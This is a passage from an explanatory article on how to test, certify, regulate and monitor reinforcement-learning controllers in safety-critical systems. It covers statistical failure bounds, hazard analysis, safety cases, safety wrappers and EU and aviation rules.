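Engineers can learn more from each run by testing where failures are likely. If ice is the only danger and occurs in 1% of journeys, 1,000 clean runs on ice put an upper bound of 0.003% on the overall failure rate, a hundred times lower than the bound from 1,000 clean runs in random weather. But engineers need to know how common ice is and have independent evidence that the policy does not fail on dry roads. The adversarial searches described earlier find dangerous conditions but don't measure how often they occur, so the share of adversarial runs that fail does not estimate the failure rate in operation.

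*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) presents a four-step method that uses test runs to decide where a policy needs more training. The method does not require the plant's equations.

1. An ordinary algorithm trains the policy, and a second network learns to compress the camera images of the plant into a short list of numbers.
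2. The policy makes 1,000 runs, each of which counts as safe or unsafe.
3. The method fits two probabilistic barrier certificates to these runs. Each is a linear function of the compressed image that marks out a region from which violations should be rare. One region is drawn strictly and the other generously.
4. Training continues from starting states that tend to lead into the gap between the two regions, where the evidence is least clear. The method then calculates the limits again.

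A certificate fitted to data looks better on those data than on new runs, so the limit has to allow for the fitting. If the certificate has m adjustable numbers and k of the N runs broke the constraint, the theorem that Prashant and Easwaran use supports a violation probability of at most ε when

C(k + m − 1, k) · Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, with i running from 0 to k + m − 1

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and 1 − δ is the confidence. With no violations and one adjustable number, the condition reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ, the calculation for clean runs.

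The method was tested at 99.9% confidence on a cart-pole and on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the lower and upper limits on the probability of breaking the constraint.

| Training | Ant | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 11–41% | 21–48% |
| Further ordinary training | 20–45% | 21–43% |
| Further training against an adversary | 9–24% | 10–19% |
| Further training from the selected states | 9–18% | 10–15% |

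The selected starting states narrowed the range considerably and raised the average reward. But even the lower limits are around 10%, so neither policy is close to safe enough for a dangerous plant. The figures may also be too optimistic, because they come from a shortened version of the theorem. With no violations and one adjustable number, that version gives a limit of zero however few runs there are, while the full theorem gives 0.69% for 1,000 runs.

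Prashant and Easwaran also assume that the sampled runs represent those in operation. Better sampling reduces the number of runs needed, but it can't remove that assumption.

### Finding the hazards

Testers can count only the failures they thought to look for. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is a systematic way to look for hazards. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then ask how each control action could cause such a state, for example if the controller issues it too late or not at all.

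A neural network controller is hard to analyse in parts because it has no separate components for navigation, braking and landing. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the mission into phases. The policy learns the whole task, but analysts evaluate each phase separately. They add increasing amounts of wind, sensor noise or delay, trace the failures to unsafe actions, and use the results to set operating limits or change the training.

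The method was applied to a simulated drone that had to deliver a package in a forest. One requirement was that the drone stay at least 0.25 m from every obstacle. The analysis divided the mission into three phases (take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing), but the published results cover only obstacle avoidance. In that phase the drone had to fly round a tree, with 20 runs for each condition.

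| Wind speed | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The success rate fell to 90% with a cluster of three trees and no wind. The analysts attributed most failures to corrections of the wrong size, a finding that is more useful to a designer than a failure rate alone. They added training stages with stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but have not yet reported the results.

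Senczyszyn and colleagues' data do not support their conclusion that the original policy is safe to use near its training conditions, with wind up to 4.5 m/s. At 95% confidence, one failure in 20 runs is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 22%, and even 20 runs without a failure rule out only rates above 14%. The drone also broke the 0.25 m requirement in the runs without wind, although it reached its target every time.

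The method mainly helps engineers decide what to test. It found a sensitivity to wind that an average over mild conditions would have hidden. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to find every hazard, relies on experts to divide the mission sensibly, and inherits any errors in the simulator. Engineers can use the same kind of analysis to decide which constraints a wrapper should enforce.

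### Putting the evidence together

Engineers in nuclear power, railways and other hazardous industries often present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. They start with one claim, divide it into smaller ones and attach evidence to each.

For the driverless car, the main claim might be that it will not hit the wall on this test track. One possible division is:

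| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The wrapper keeps the car out of the wall if the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² | Proof |
| The brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² on every surface the car may use | Brake tests, wet and dry; a rule against driving on ice |
| The distance reading is never wrong by more than 1 m | Calibration and fault tests |
| The wrapper always answers within 0.1 seconds | Timing analysis on the real computer |
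| Nothing on the track moves | Fences and access rules |

The policy does not appear in this argument, and most of the evidence comes from ordinary engineering. The table also shows where evidence is missing. In the damp-road collision described earlier, the missing evidence would be for the second claim, and in the case of the reversing lorry it would be for the last.

If the safety argument depends on the policy itself, it must also cover the reward, the simulator and the training. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) presents AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of AMLAS, which is a method for building such arguments about networks trained on labelled examples. AMLAS-RL builds the argument in repeated rounds, and the paper illustrates it with a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding. A clear argument can still rest on a false claim, so reviewers need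 to look for reasons each claim might fail.

### What aviation authorities ask for

As of December 2026, no aviation authority had finished rules for certifying policies trained by reinforcement learning. The closest work in Europe is at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), whose 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work with them. In it, the agency asks for "learning assurance", or planned and documented steps to find errors in the data and training and to show that the network performs as intended on inputs it has not seen.

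In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of the paper that adds reinforcement learning. It also covers advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. The paper is guidance and would not be legally binding even when final.

A separate process is turning the earlier guidance into rules. EASA says the first proposal, published in November 2025, is intended to apply the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. It covers only AI that assists or cooperates with people, so a policy that flies an aircraft by itself falls outside it. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments closed in March and that the agency had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

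The US FAA's roadmap distinguishes learned systems, whose weights are fixed after training, from learning systems, which keep changing in operation. The distinction matters for test evidence because a clean record applies only to the weights that were tested. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods and does not set requirements that manufacturers could certify a policy against.

### Machines, industrial plants and infrastructure

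IEC 61508, which covers the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems, is the basic international standard for industrial plants. It assigns each safety function one of four safety integrity levels. For a function that operates continuously, level 1 allows a dangerous failure rate of up to one per 100,000 hours and level 4 up to one per 100 million. By the earlier calculation, showing that a function meets its limit by testing alone would take 34 years on one plant for level 1 and 34,000 years for level 4. The standard therefore also relies on how engineers design, review and check the system.

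That approach suits software whose requirements engineers can trace to particular lines of code. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4, and it has no method for assuring a learned policy. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, begins to address this. It separates AI that existing standards can cover, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. It also considers how the AI is used, from performing a safety function to having no influence on one. The report contains no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been working on a specification that would include them, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

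The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists AI safety components of products and critical infrastructure as high-risk. The requirements were to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready.

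| Where the AI safety component is used | Rules | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water supply | AI Act requirements for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices | AI Act requirements for high-risk systems | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements still to be added | 20 January 2027; AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
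| Aircraft | Aviation rules that take the AI Act's requirements into account | Not yet fixed |

The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only optimises performance or adds convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A policy that saves energy in an office building would probably not count as a safety component, but one that controls the pressure in a district heating network could. The definition does not specify how to treat a policy behind a wrapper. If the wrapper stops every dangerous command, a manufacturer could argue that the policy's failure endangers nobody and that only the wrapper is a safety component.

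The European Union has a separate law for machinery, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). It requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", according to the European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*. This clearly includes a safety component that keeps learning, but it is less clear whether it includes a frozen network, which evolved only before installation.

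The trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that the Omnibus leaves workers without AI-specific safeguards until August 2028. They describe a forklift that does not brake because its AI fails to recognise a person, with no record of why. Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. They also worry that a narrower definition could exclude AI-supported braking. The present definition should still include it, since a brake that fails endangers people. Workers will lack AI-specific safeguards until 2028, although the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply before then.

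Government advice on industrial control systems is less specific about the evidence needed. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The document advises operators to understand the risks of AI, use it only where the benefits justify them, keep people responsible for safety and ensure the plant can continue safely if the AI fails. It is not legally binding and sets no maximum failure rate for controllers.

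### Certifying the wrapper and not the policy

No authority has an accepted way to certify a complex policy without other safeguards, so engineers commonly treat the policy as untrusted. They assume it could output any action and base the safety case on a wrapper or a separate shutdown system. Conventional plants are similar in that a protection system can stop the process if the ordinary controller fails.

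A safety wrapper makes the evidence much easier to collect. If the target is less than one accident in 1,000 years, direct testing would need 3,000 years of operation without an accident for 95% confidence. With a wrapper, an accident happens only if the policy makes a dangerous request and the wrapper fails to stop it. The target is met if the policy makes fewer than one dangerous request a year and the wrapper fails on fewer than one in 1,000 of them. Three years without a dangerous request support the first figure, and 3,000 successful interventions, most of them staged, support the second. Each figure has 95% confidence, so together they have at least 90%.

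The policy still matters, because the same wrapper would allow an accident about every ten years if the policy made 100 dangerous requests a year. IEC 61508 accordingly uses a failure probability per demand only for protection needed no more than once a year. Protection needed more often has to meet a limit on dangerous failures per hour. That limit would apply to the wrapper for some of the policies in the earlier experiments, which needed correction in more than a quarter of their steps.

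Multiplying the two figures assumes that the wrapper is no more likely to fail when the policy makes a dangerous request. This may be false if the policy and the wrapper share a sensor. If 1% of dangerous requests result from a sensor fault that also causes the wrapper to fail, the accident rate rises from one in 1,000 years to about one in 90. Staged interventions with working sensors would not reveal this. The wrapper therefore needs its own sensors, computer and power supply, or good evidence that the shared ones will not fail dangerously.

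The other main advantage is that a team can retrain the policy as often as it likes without redoing the wrapper's proof, the most expensive part of the safety case, provided that the new policy does not output dangerous commands more often than the old one.

Critics have good reasons to doubt that this is enough. Senczyszyn and colleagues note that shields are poor at handling behaviour that designers did not anticipate. For example, a policy could wear out a valve by moving it constantly within its permitted range. As described earlier, some plants also have no safe fallback, and some provably safe regions are too small to be useful.

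The wrapper approach is strongest where a safe state is easy to reach and engineers can measure the danger independently, such as in a chemical reactor with a separate temperature sensor and an emergency cooling valve. It suits a walking robot in a crowd poorly, because the robot has no simple safe state and the wrapper would have to recognise people as reliably as the policy does. For systems like this, the safety case has to include evidence about the learned parts.

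### Monitoring after release

Approval depends on assumptions that can become false as brakes wear, sensors drift and operators start using a plant in new ways. Counting accidents would reveal this too late, so engineers need earlier signs, such as how often the wrapper intervenes, how far the plant's response differs from the model's prediction, and how often measurements fall outside the range seen in training.

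An operator who runs an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day will eventually get an alarm even if nothing has changed. An anytime-valid test keeps the total probability of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the operator checks.

Suppose the wrapper intervened in 1% of hours when the controller was approved, and the operator wants to notice a rise to 3%. The monitor starts with a score of 1. After each hour with an intervention, it multiplies the score by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and after each hour without one, by 0.97/0.99 ≈ 0.98. If the true rate is still 1%, the expected score stays at 1, so the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. If the rate is 3% from the start, the score typically reaches 20 in about a week and a half.

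The score usually falls during normal operation, which slows later detection. After 1,000 normal hours it might be around 0.0001, and a rise to 3% would then take about six weeks to detect. Resetting the score regularly makes detection faster but allows more false alarms. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies anytime-valid methods to learned certificates. An alarm is useful only if the operator has decided beforehand what to do, such as returning to the backup controller while engineers investigate.

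To replay an incident, an investigator needs records of the measurements, the policy's requests, the wrapper's corrections and the exact version of each program. The European Union has told the Commission to include the AI Act's provisions on logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents in the new machinery requirements. The forklift example lacks these records.

### Approving a retrained policy

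A retrained policy starts with no operating record of its own, so if engineers retrain it often, no version runs long enough to establish a low failure rate. If they replace the policy every week, a faultless week rules out only failure rates above about one failure in 56 hours. With daily retraining, as in the two cooled buildings, the figure is one in eight hours.

When a policy is retrained often, engineers can test the retraining procedure instead of each new policy. If 59 policies produced by the same procedure all pass a thorough set of tests, engineers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the procedure's policies would fail those tests. This is weak evidence about the next policy, and it holds only if the data, the plant and the software stay comparable. Most of the assurance therefore has to come from a safety wrapper that does not change when the policy is retrained.

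A cautious release runs the new policy first on recorded data and in simulation, then alongside the old policy without control of the plant, and then with limited authority. Running the two policies side by side reveals strange control requests and missed deadlines. But the old policy still determines which states the plant visits, so this stage cannot show whether the closed loop would be stable under the new policy. The slow instability in the earlier policy iteration example would appear only after the new policy took over. The old policy should stay installed so that operators can return to it quickly.

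Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment if it is substantially modified. For a system that continues to learn, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial. A provider could therefore seek approval for a range of updates, such as new weights for the same network within fixed command limits. It would need evidence that every policy the update procedure might produce is acceptable, which is again easiest to show with an independent wrapper.

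A high-risk system already on the market when the new requirements begin to apply can generally continue without meeting them until its design changes significantly. The European Union does not say whether retraining alone counts as a significant change. If regulators decide that it does not, a plant could run a policy with entirely new behaviour without anyone reviewing its approval. If they treat every update as significant, operators may avoid retraining even when wear or new equipment has made the old policy less safe.
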